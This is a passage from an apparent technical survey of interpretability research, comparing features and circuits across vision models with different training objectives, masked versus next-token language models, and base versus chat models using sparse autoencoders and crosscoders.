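A score from a single dataset covers only the distinctions in that dataset, so it can mislead. Two models might represent photographs of animals in the same way but medical scans quite differently. The researchers suggest that training on labels and captions fits a model to particular categories, so its representations of anything else generalise poorly. They also say the cause may simply be that they usually took activations from a different kind of layer in the self-supervised models, perhaps one further from the training task.

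The link between performance and similarity also varied by dataset. On single-domain datasets, such as those of flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The ImageNet result is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models grow more alike as they improve. The researchers conclude that whether the hypothesis's claims hold depends on the dataset.

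In this study, the training objective is heavily entangled with the training data. Only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an expanded version of ImageNet, was supervised. Strictly, the result is therefore about combinations of objective and data rather than objectives alone. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second image set, with objects in cluttered scenes, and the ranking of models largely held (a correlation of 0.81). But both sets show everyday objects, the content on which models agree most consistently.

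### One dictionary for three models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single sparse dictionary on the final-layer activations of three vision transformers to identify individual features the models share. ViT learned from ImageNet labels and SigLIP from images paired with captions. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images by matching its outputs for different crops of the same image and by predicting masked patches.

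Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At every training step, the procedure picks one model at random and encodes its activations as a few active features. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's activations from those same features. If the chosen model is *i*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\rVert_F,$$

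where $A^{(j)}$ holds model *j*'s activations, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder and $D^{(j)}$ is a decoder. The step ends with an update to model *i*'s encoder and decoder. Features that help to reconstruct all three models lower the loss most.

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. A second group was active mainly in two of the three, and few features were active mainly in one. A feature can be active equally often in each model but respond to different things, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it was active in all three on the same image patch. This was true of 27% of activations in DINOv2, 33% in ViT and 34% in SigLIP. For the 100 or so most important features, the figure was 50–80%.

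Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the more often a feature was active in all three models together, the more it contributed to the reconstruction (a correlation of 0.63), whereas Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between sharing and importance. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. In the dictionary study by Thasarathan and colleagues, a feature that is active often will tend to score highly on both measures, and joint training favours shared features. Mahner and colleagues' test is fairer because they decomposed each model separately.

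Joint training may also create features that an SAE trained on a single model would not learn. Only 38% of the shared dictionary's features for ViT had a close match in an SAE trained on ViT alone, and the figures were 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The researchers compared these numbers with random vectors. Two SAEs trained separately on the same model would have been a better baseline, since they might not match each other closely either.

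The features found in only one model fit well with how that model was trained. In DINOv2, some responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, to objects at different depths, or to the corners and top faces of boxes. Training a model to match different views of a scene plausibly rewards geometric features like these. In SigLIP, one feature responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star", and another to musical instruments and written notes. But the three models differ in training data as well as objective, and ViT might represent depth in an earlier layer that the study did not examine.

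Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) later tested the link between objects and written words under tighter control in *Reading Between the Layers*. They compared three transformers of about a billion parameters trained on the same data: CLIP, which learns from captions; DINO, which matches crops; and MAE, a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches. They showed each model photographs of objects and pictures of the objects' written names, then trained a classifier on one kind of image and tested it on the other. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of horses had to recognise the word "horse".

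All three models represented objects and words well separately, but only CLIP connected the two, mainly in the last tenth of its layers. In those layers, CLIP placed a photograph of a horse closer to the word "horse" than to "house", while DINO and MAE did not. Since the models were trained on the same data, CLIP's caption objective is the most likely cause. However, a 7-billion-parameter DINO trained on more data developed a measurable link without captions. A feature that depends on the objective at one scale may therefore appear under other objectives at a larger scale, as the convergence argument predicts.

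### Where masked and contrastive transformers differ

The basic contrast between masked and contrastive transformers comes from studies of fairly small models. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two 12-layer transformers trained on ImageNet, one with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and the other with the masked method SimMIM. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, which serve as its tokens. In the later layers of the contrastive model, heads attended across the whole image, and the pattern was almost the same for every patch receiving information. In the masked model, heads attended mostly to nearby patches, and the pattern depended on the receiving patch.

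This makes sense because contrastive training matches two crops of an image, which requires a summary of the whole picture, while masked training restores missing patches, which requires local detail. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a similar contrast mathematically, in which masked training produces diverse attention patterns and contrastive training collapses to global ones.

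The differences start early in the network. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared MAE with MoCo v3 and DINO, again with the same architecture and data. (DINO does not contrast a photograph with others, but most studies group it with contrastive methods.) MoCo v3 and DINO had very similar representations, and MAE's differed from both. The first quarter of MAE's layers corresponded to the first half of the other two models' layers, and the differences were largest in the attention and normalisation layers. A convolutional network and a transformer that both learned by matching views were more alike than two transformers with different objectives.

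Object class was also harder to read from MAE than from MoCo v3. A linear probe on the final layer reached 67.7% accuracy for MAE and 76.3% for MoCo v3. Giving the probe every layer raised MAE's accuracy to 70.1% and slightly lowered MoCo v3's. Some of the class information missing from MAE's final layer was therefore present in earlier layers, so probing only the final layer would have underestimated what MAE represents.

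The division between the two families is not always so sharp. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) studied six transformers, two each with supervised, contrastive and masked training. In the final layer, MAE's patch representations were more similar to those of MoCo v3 and DINO than to those of BEiT, the other masked model. BEiT does the reconstruction in its last layers, whereas MAE does it in a separate decoder that its developers discard after training, so where a model does the reconstruction can matter as much as the masking. All six models also had heads that attend to a patch at a fixed offset, such as the one directly above, and in all six, attention was about as good at picking out foreground objects by layers 3 to 6 as in any later layer.

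Newer work also qualifies Park and colleagues' popular claim that contrastive models rely on shape and masked models on texture. They based it partly on how well classifiers built on each model handled photographs with altered textures. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 transformers differently. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a patch belonged to the foreground object, then applied them unchanged to images in which random textures or colours filled each region. Most probes still worked well. Masked models tended to do best overall and label-trained models worst, although one label-trained model was a clear exception.

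The two results are compatible, because a model can use shape to separate an object from its background and still use texture to identify it. The masked models in the newer study also differed in their training. One learned to reconstruct CLIP's features instead of pixels, and another had trained on text and then on ImageNet labels. The description "masked models rely on texture" is too broad to transfer from one masked model to another.

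*Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that vision transformers that predict an image piece by piece compress information strongly in their middle layers, as next-token language models do, while most other vision transformers build up their features more evenly.

### Does fine-tuning remove the difference?

Fine-tuning on labels removes much of the difference between MAE and MoCo v3. When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned MAE to classify ImageNet photographs, its representations became highly similar to those of a MoCo v3 model that had not been fine-tuned. The attention layers, which had differed greatly, became some of the most similar. Class information moved into MAE's final layer, and adding earlier layers no longer helped a probe. A class feature found in a fine-tuned MAE may therefore have been in other layers, or not linearly readable at all, before fine-tuning.

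Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning shrank two differences between a masked model and a contrastive one but didn't remove them. The masked model still relied more on texture and fine detail, and its attention still generally depended more on the receiving patch. In a test they ran only once, they also reset some layers to untrained values before fine-tuning. Resetting the early layers hurt the masked model more than the contrastive one, which suggests that even after fine-tuning, the masked model depended on what those layers had learned in pretraining.

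### An experiment that would settle it

No published comparison varies only the objective and also measures how much two training runs with the same objective differ. The ceiling of 0.84 from Mahner and colleagues doesn't measure that difference, because it comes from decomposing the same trained network several times. Two networks trained from different random starting weights might agree much less.

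A decisive experiment would train one transformer architecture on a single set of images that have both labels and captions. Some copies would learn from the labels, some from the captions, some by matching crops and some by restoring masked patches, with several random starts for each objective and at least two model sizes. The experiment would also have to vary augmentations separately from the objective, because augmentations can affect which model does better. When Shekhar and colleagues tested object detection on frozen features, standard DINO did better than MAE, but DINO retrained without its usual scheme of many differently sized crops did slightly worse (29.97 against 30.25 on the standard precision score).

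The researchers would then extract features from every layer of each model separately, match them across models using images from several domains, and test whether removing the matched features impairs the same abilities in each model. If the objective hardly matters, features should recur across models trained with different objectives about as often as across models that differ only in their random starts. A lower rate would suggest that the objective matters, and the larger models would show whether the gap closes with scale. Features that match but sit in different layers would support the view that findings about what a model represents can transfer even when findings about where it represents it cannot.

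## Do circuits found in next-token models appear in masked language models?

Masked language models contain some of the circuitry found in next-token models. Small masked models copy repeated text in the same two stages as next-token models, but their circuit has an extra branch and starts its search from different information. The evidence for larger models is weaker. Researchers have compared next-token models with masked models made by training them further, but the overlap between their circuits is hard to interpret because circuits also vary a good deal within a single model.

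### Induction in a next-token model

Given the sequence "beagle slept … beagle", with each word as one token, a next-token model that has learned induction predicts "slept", even if that pair of words never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage circuit that does this. The earlier head stores, at "slept", the information that the previous token was "beagle". At the second "beagle", the later head (the induction head) attends to "slept" because the stored information matches the current token, and raises the probability that "slept" comes next.

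In an attention head, the attending position produces a query, each position it can attend to produces a key, and the head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Here the query comes from the visible token "beagle", and the key comes from the information that the earlier head wrote at "slept". A single layer cannot do this, because the earlier head must write that information before the later head can compute a key from it.

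Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that induction heads in small attention-only models account for most of the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

A masked model cannot search in the same way. Suppose the second passage contains "beagle", then a hidden token, then "on". The model has to predict the hidden token, but that position contains no word to search with, because all hidden positions look the same at the input. However, the model has access to "on" to the right.

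### The same task under two objectives

Catruna and Radoi trained next-token and masked diffusion models with one, two or three attention layers, using three runs for each combination. Their test sequences consisted of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The score is the increase, in nats, in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a sequence that has no repeat. An increase of one nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times as probable.

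One-layer models of both kinds scored close to zero, while deeper ones acquired induction abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of 250,000 training steps. The two-layer masked models did about equally well whether the intact copy came before the gap (4.13 nats) or after it (4.07). A next-token model has no equivalent of the second case.

In the masked models' two-sided circuit, early heads record the left and right neighbours of both the masked position and the tokens in the intact copy. Later heads attend from the masked position to the token with the same neighbours and copy it. For example, if the mask is between "beagle" and "on", they copy "slept" from the intact phrase "beagle slept on". The early heads therefore supply both the query and the key, whereas in a next-token model the current token can supply the query itself.

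The circuit appeared in all six masked models that Catruna and Radoi analysed, three with two layers and three with three layers. Each model had one dominant head for the left neighbour, one for the right, and four or five copying heads in the second layer. From the masked position, the copying heads put between 25% and 70% of their attention on the correct position, while the next-highest head put about 3% there. The heads' positions within a layer varied between runs.

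The two branches can also work separately. Catruna and Radoi built prompts containing two passages that supported different answers, one matching only the left neighbour and the other only the right. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. Ablating the head for the left neighbour moved the prediction towards the answer in the passage that matched the right neighbour, and ablating the head for the right neighbour did the opposite.

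The masked models' advantage at induction came from seeing more text. The two-layer masked models scored 4.39 nats with four tokens visible on each side of the gap, but only 2.23 when the four tokens on the right were hidden. The next-token models scored 3.46. Text further to the right stayed visible, so the masked models did not see quite what a next-token model sees. This probably made little difference, because matching text more than two tokens from the gap added almost nothing to the score in another test.

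So the circuit's two-stage structure carried over, but the search direction and the source of the query changed. A researcher who looked in a masked model for heads that take their query from the current token would miss the copying heads.

The head for the right neighbour depends on the attention mask (the rule about which positions each position may attend to), which changed along with the objective. The change in the query likely results from hiding the token, so it would probably remain in a masked language model that could attend only to the left.

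Catruna and Radoi also found that their masked models represent the fraction of the sequence that is masked, which next-token models have no use for. This fraction is not given as an input. After the first attention layer, a linear probe on a single position predicted it with an *R*² of 0.82 to 0.91, up from about zero at the input. Patching the corresponding direction from a heavily masked sequence into a lightly masked one made the model's prediction less certain. On average, the patch reproduced about 40% of the difference between the two sequences, ranging from 13% to 88% across models.

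The models in this experiment are tiny and have no MLPs, the non-attention layers that make up much of a normal transformer. For the circuit analysis, Catruna and Radoi also removed the normalisation layers and briefly retrained the models. Testing on random tokens isolates copying well, but it does not show whether the same circuit handles repetition in ordinary text.

### Large models converted from next-token to masked prediction

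*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the masked diffusion models trained from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA. All four models have about 7 billion parameters.

Kong and colleagues used four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with the right name. In greater-than, it supplies a year later than the one in the prompt. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24. Infilling asks for a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides. They class the first two as prefix tasks, which a model can solve using only the text to the left, and the other two as global tasks. For each task and pair of models, they analysed 500 examples that both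 models had solved. Both models solved only about 20% of the Countdown problems, so the Countdown circuits come from an unrepresentative set of problems.

To find the circuits, they scored every edge, or connection between components. Patching each edge of a large model with what it would carry on a corrupted input, such as a prompt with the names changed, takes too long. Edge attribution estimates the result from gradients:

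$$s(e) = \sum_i \bigl(a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_0)\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigl(x_0 + \alpha(x_1 - x_0)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $a_i$ are the numbers that pass along edge *e*, $x_1$ is the normal input, $x_0$ is the corrupted one, and *M* measures the model's preference for the right answer. The first factor is how much the edge's content changes between the two inputs. The integral is how sensitive *M* is to that content, averaged over points between the two inputs.

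Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores in each model and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. They also calculated the average depth of each circuit,

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer *l*. A lower number means that more of the important computation happens early.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Depth in next-token model | Depth in masked model |
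|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (prefix) | Qwen / Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object (prefix) | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than (prefix) | Qwen / Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than (prefix) | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown (global) | Qwen / Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown (global) | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
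| Infilling (global) | Qwen / Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling (global) | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion mostly preserves the old circuits on prefix tasks but reorganises them on global tasks, moving computation into earlier layers. The best evidence for this is that the circuits for the global tasks countdown and infilling moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both model pairs, while the circuit for indirect object identification, a prefix task, moved slightly later. But the circuit for greater-than, also a prefix task, moved 4 to 6 layers earlier, so the tasks look more like a gradient than two groups.

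Answer length would explain the gradient just as well. The answer is one token long for indirect object identification, two for greater-than, three or four for infilling, and 12 or 13 for Countdown. In both pairs, the circuit moved further towards the early layers as the answer got longer. Kong and colleagues found that the gap did not widen with more denoising steps, the passes in which a diffusion model fills in its answer, but they did not test the effect of answer length.

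The same check casts doubt on the infilling result. Dream's infilling circuit had a depth of about 10.6 with two or four denoising steps, but 3.8 with the three steps used in the main analysis. Using the 10.6 figure, the shift towards early layers shrinks from 9.9 layers to about 3, which is smaller than the shift for greater-than. Kong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Edge overlap does not separate the two groups of tasks cleanly either. In the Qwen pair, infilling has a higher overlap than indirect object identification. In the LLaMA pair, the prefix tasks do have higher overlaps, but values of 0.088 and 0.054 are weak evidence that conversion preserved their circuits. The figures also depend on how the researchers corrupt the input. A harder corruption for indirect object identification, which swapped in the other name from the same prompt, gave an overlap of 0.390, higher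 than any in the table.

Kong and colleagues also report that masked models distribute computation over more components. They projected the output of each important component onto the vocabulary and measured the gap between the top two tokens. On the greater-than task, the average gap was 3.11 for Qwen and 0.09 for Dream. But it was only 0.11 for LLaMA, also a next-token model, and 0.04 for DiffuLLaMA. The large difference between Qwen and Dream may therefore have more to do with Qwen than with next-token prediction.

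### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 0.193 means that the two circuits share about 324 of the 1,000 edges in each. Kong and colleagues do not provide a baseline for judging whether that is a lot. Their confidence intervals show how much the overlap between two models varies with the choice of prompts, but not how much two circuits from the same model would overlap.

A graph of this kind for LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share less than one edge on average by chance. Even the Qwen pair on Countdown shares about 16 edges, well above that. But exceeding chance is a weak test, because some edges, such as those leading straight to the output, may score highly on almost any task.

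Repeated searches within one model give a more useful comparison. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran edge attribution on resampled sets of prompts and found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from the same model. For Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was 0.39 on indirect object identification and 0.42 on greater-than. The overlap between Qwen and Dream on these tasks is roughly half to two-thirds of the overlap within one model. The comparison is rough because the Llama circuits had far fewer than 1,000 edges and came from a smaller model.

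The wording of the prompts can matter even more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Méloux and colleagues found much smaller effects from paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they used other tasks and averaged over many prompts.

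Two circuits can also do the same task with few edges in common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges and an overlap of 4.1%, that each performed indirect object identification perfectly on its own. They penalised overlap during the search, so an ordinary search would not necessarily find such different circuits. Still, their result means that the low figures for the LLaMA pair cannot by themselves establish a change of mechanism.

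A better test is whether one circuit can work in place of the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task much like induction. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens with different frequencies in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, yet edges specific to one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. In those models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

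Kong and colleagues ran ablations but did not swap circuits between models. On indirect object identification, removing the edges shared by both circuits cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. This suggests that the inherited edges account for much of the performance on this task, even though the circuits overlap only modestly. The control is imperfect because edges that appear in both circuits probably have higher scores to begin with.

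On Countdown, removing the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of the masked model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. This shows that the early layers matter on this task. Kong and colleagues don't report the same ablation on the next-token model, which they would need to show that conversion made those layers matter more.

Even a convincing difference between the paired models could not be attributed to the training objective alone. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that conversion also introduces new training data and a new way of producing answers.

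### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

Researchers have also studied masked models with sparse autoencoders. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained them on two masked diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two next-token models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The autoencoders had the same size and training data for all four models. The method needed one change for the diffusion models, which was to train separate autoencoders on activations at masked and visible positions.

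The dictionaries reconstructed the activations well and yielded features that a language model could describe, such as one for mentions of the "Internet of Things". Wang and colleagues also used these features to steer the diffusion models, which often worked better than steering next-token models. However, they repeated the intervention at each of 30 denoising steps, so they did not treat the two kinds of model equally. Dictionaries trained on Dream's base version also worked on its instruction-tuned version, except in the deepest layer tested.

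Researchers often test a dictionary by replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring the model's loss. The loss normally rises because the reconstruction leaves something out, and a small rise suggests that the dictionary has captured most of what the model uses. In the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, the loss fell instead when few features were active at a time. This effect was absent or much weaker in next-token models.

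A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so if the loss falls, the dictionary's reconstruction must be altering the computation in a way that happens to help, perhaps by removing activity that interferes with the prediction. A low loss after insertion is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is faithful in the early layers of diffusion models, though the same loss would be reassuring in a next-token model.

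These results show only that the method transfers. Wang and colleagues trained each model's dictionaries separately and did not match features between Qwen and Dream, so their study does not show how many features the models share.

### What would settle the question

All of this work concerns masked diffusion models. There seems to be no sound circuit comparison between BERT-type models, which usually train with a roughly fixed share of hidden tokens, and matched GPT-type models. Weller and colleagues' matched pairs of masked and next-token models would suit such a comparison, but so far researchers have mainly compared the models' abilities. A search for induction in these pairs would show whether the two-sided circuit also forms in larger models trained on ordinary text. It could also test whether the feature for the fraction of hidden tokens depends on training with a varying masking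 rate.

Separating the effect of the objective from that of the attention mask requires a third kind of model. Next-token training does not work with attention in both directions, because the model could attend to the token it has to predict. Masked training does work with attention only to the left, although the model then has less context. Researchers could therefore train next-token models, masked models that attend only to the left, and masked models that attend in both directions, with several runs of each. If the query in the left-only masked models still comes from the head that records the left neighbour, then hiding the token is responsible for that change, rather than the attention mask.

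For converted models such as Dream, the missing control is a copy of Qwen trained further on the same text with next-token prediction. Researchers would search for circuits in Qwen, this copy and Dream, repeating the search on resampled prompts and using prefix and global tasks with answers of the same length. The models' edges correspond because they share an architecture and a starting point. Researchers could therefore run Dream with only the edges of Qwen's circuit active. If Dream still solved the task, the mechanism would have carried over, even if the circuits found in Qwen and Dream shared few edges. If Dream failed but the further-trained copy of Qwen succeeded with the same edges, the conversion to masked prediction would be the likely cause.

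## Does post-training create new features or reuse old ones?

A base model and the chat model made from it share an architecture and most of their training, so researchers can apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one directly to the other. Base-model SAEs usually work on chat models, and most features appear in both models. But many features become active in different contexts after post-training, and a small number appear only in the chat model. With current methods, researchers cannot tell whether these are new features or old ones being reused.

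### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions. They then spliced each base SAE's reconstructions into the matching chat model and measured its next-token loss on web text. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}},$$

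where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the layer's activations are all zero. A score of 100% means that the splice does no harm.

| Chat model | Loss recovered, chat SAE | Loss recovered, base SAE | Unexplained variance, chat SAE | Unexplained variance, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.01% | 98.85% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 95.75% | 97.64% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
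| Gemma v1 2B | 99.40% | 25.32% | 0.21 | 16 |

On Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved the chat model's loss almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat model, but it explained less of the variance. Both loss scores are inflated because the baseline is zeroing a whole layer, which raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. On Qwen, the base SAE preserved the loss better than the chat SAE did but reconstructed the activations much worse, so a good loss score does not mean that a dictionary has captured everything in the chat model. The two Mistral SAEs also scored similarly on the model's own replies to about 50 instructions (97.42% and 97.67%), which may be a better test of a chat model than web text.

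Gemma v1 2B is the clear case where transfer failed. Splicing the base model's SAE into the chat model raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far from the 12.45 that results from zeroing the layer. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. An SAE therefore won't always transfer from a base model to its chat version, and it helps to check how much post-training changed the weights.

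The table also leaves out activations with very large norms, which make up less than 1% of activations and occur mostly at newlines and at the special token that opens a text. An SAE trained on one model reconstructs them badly in the other. Including them raised the base SAE's unexplained variance on Mistral from 0.39 to 0.68. The base SAE was originally trained on 800 million tokens, and training it on chat-model activations from only 5 million more lowered the figure to 0.35.

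Transfer may also depend on layer depth. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and Wang and colleagues found that the base dictionaries they trained on Dream transferred poorly only at the deepest layer they tested.

### The same dictionary, but different active features

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that the small effect of post-training on activations only partly explains these results. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and separated the effect of new data from the effect of a changed model. Moving from web text to conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from the change in text, so an SAE trained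 partly on conversations might avoid much of it. The Qwen models showed very little loss of either kind, possibly because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

Galichin and colleagues then ran each base model and its chat version on identical web text and picked out the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features active at a time, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them. Yet the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly changes when existing features are active, and call this feature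 drift. (Drift here does not mean that a feature's direction moves, since the dictionary is fixed.)

This is reasonable evidence that the base dictionary describes some of what changed. However, choosing the tokens on which the models differ most guarantees a fairly low overlap. The comparison also needs a baseline, because an SAE may contain several similar features, and a small, meaningless change in the activation could switch one off and another on.

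Refusal gives a more specific example. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both rankings. Chance would give far less than one, so there is some continuity, but most of the features that best distinguish harmful requests differ between the two models. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the chat model's included its usual conversation markup.

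A dictionary can therefore transfer even when its feature labels do not. Researchers usually label a feature from the inputs that activate it most. Suppose they label a base-model feature "apologies in business letters", and post-training then makes it active whenever the assistant is about to decline a request. The feature's direction still helps reconstruct the chat model's activations, so the SAE passes the splicing test, but the label is now wrong. Anyone who reuses a base dictionary needs to collect new examples from the chat model before relying on the old labels.

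### Does the old dictionary account for everything?

The refusal results from Galichin and colleagues do not establish their view that post-training recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal, and they tried to rebuild that direction from the base dictionary. The best combination of the top 64 features from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared norm unexplained. The top 64 from the base model left 88% unexplained.

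Explaining 26% is still far better than chance, because 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations would explain about 3% on average. The partial reconstruction also influenced refusal in causal tests, whereas the reconstruction from the base model's features had much weaker effects. Existing features therefore account for part of the behaviour.

The remaining 74% could consist of many weaker base features that the ranking missed, or of something the base dictionary does not contain. Adding features until the error disappears would not show which, because a dictionary of 65,536 vectors in a 2,304-dimensional space can almost certainly reproduce any direction, old or new, if it uses enough of them. Reconstruction is evidence of reuse only when a few features are enough. A base SAE also cannot show a new direction as a new feature, so the direction would appear as reconstruction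 error or as an odd mixture of old features.

### How crosscoders compare two models

A crosscoder avoids this limitation because it learns its features from both models together. For each token, an encoder reads the activations of the base and chat models and produces one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

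If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. Researchers can then count chat-only features by comparing the lengths of each feature's base and chat vectors.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this count can be badly wrong. The standard loss adds the reconstruction errors to an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active features low:

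$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

The penalty can cause two errors. One, complete shrinkage, can occur when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. A small base vector improves the reconstruction slightly but increases the penalty, so training may shrink it to zero. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, although it is still present in the base model's activations.

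In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one base-only and one chat-only. Suppose the concept has the same direction *d* and strength α in both models. One shared feature would incur a penalty of $\mu\alpha(\lVert d\rVert + \lVert d\rVert)$. The two separate features would incur the same total, $\mu\alpha\lVert d\rVert + \mu\alpha\lVert d\rVert$, and reconstruct both models equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

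To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits some target $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\rVert^2.$$

The test divides β for the base model by β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both. The test reveals shrinkage when its target is the part of the activation that the other features fail to reconstruct. It reveals decoupling when its target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, because this shows whether other features are taking the place of the supposedly missing one.

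Changing the loss prevents most of the errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on vector length, so training no longer pushes weak base vectors to zero. Instead, it keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features would use two of these activations instead of one, so training tends to produce a single shared feature.

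### What is specific to the chat model?

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features each. They counted a feature as chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and as shared if the lengths were within about 20% of each other.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
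| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model, while most of the 134 from the BatchTopK crosscoder were. The figure of 134 depends on a strict cut-off for vector length, so it is not the total number of chat-specific features. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the largest difference in length, more passed the latent-scaling test than in the L1 set.

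"Shared" does not mean unchanged either. Only 61% of the shared BatchTopK features had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

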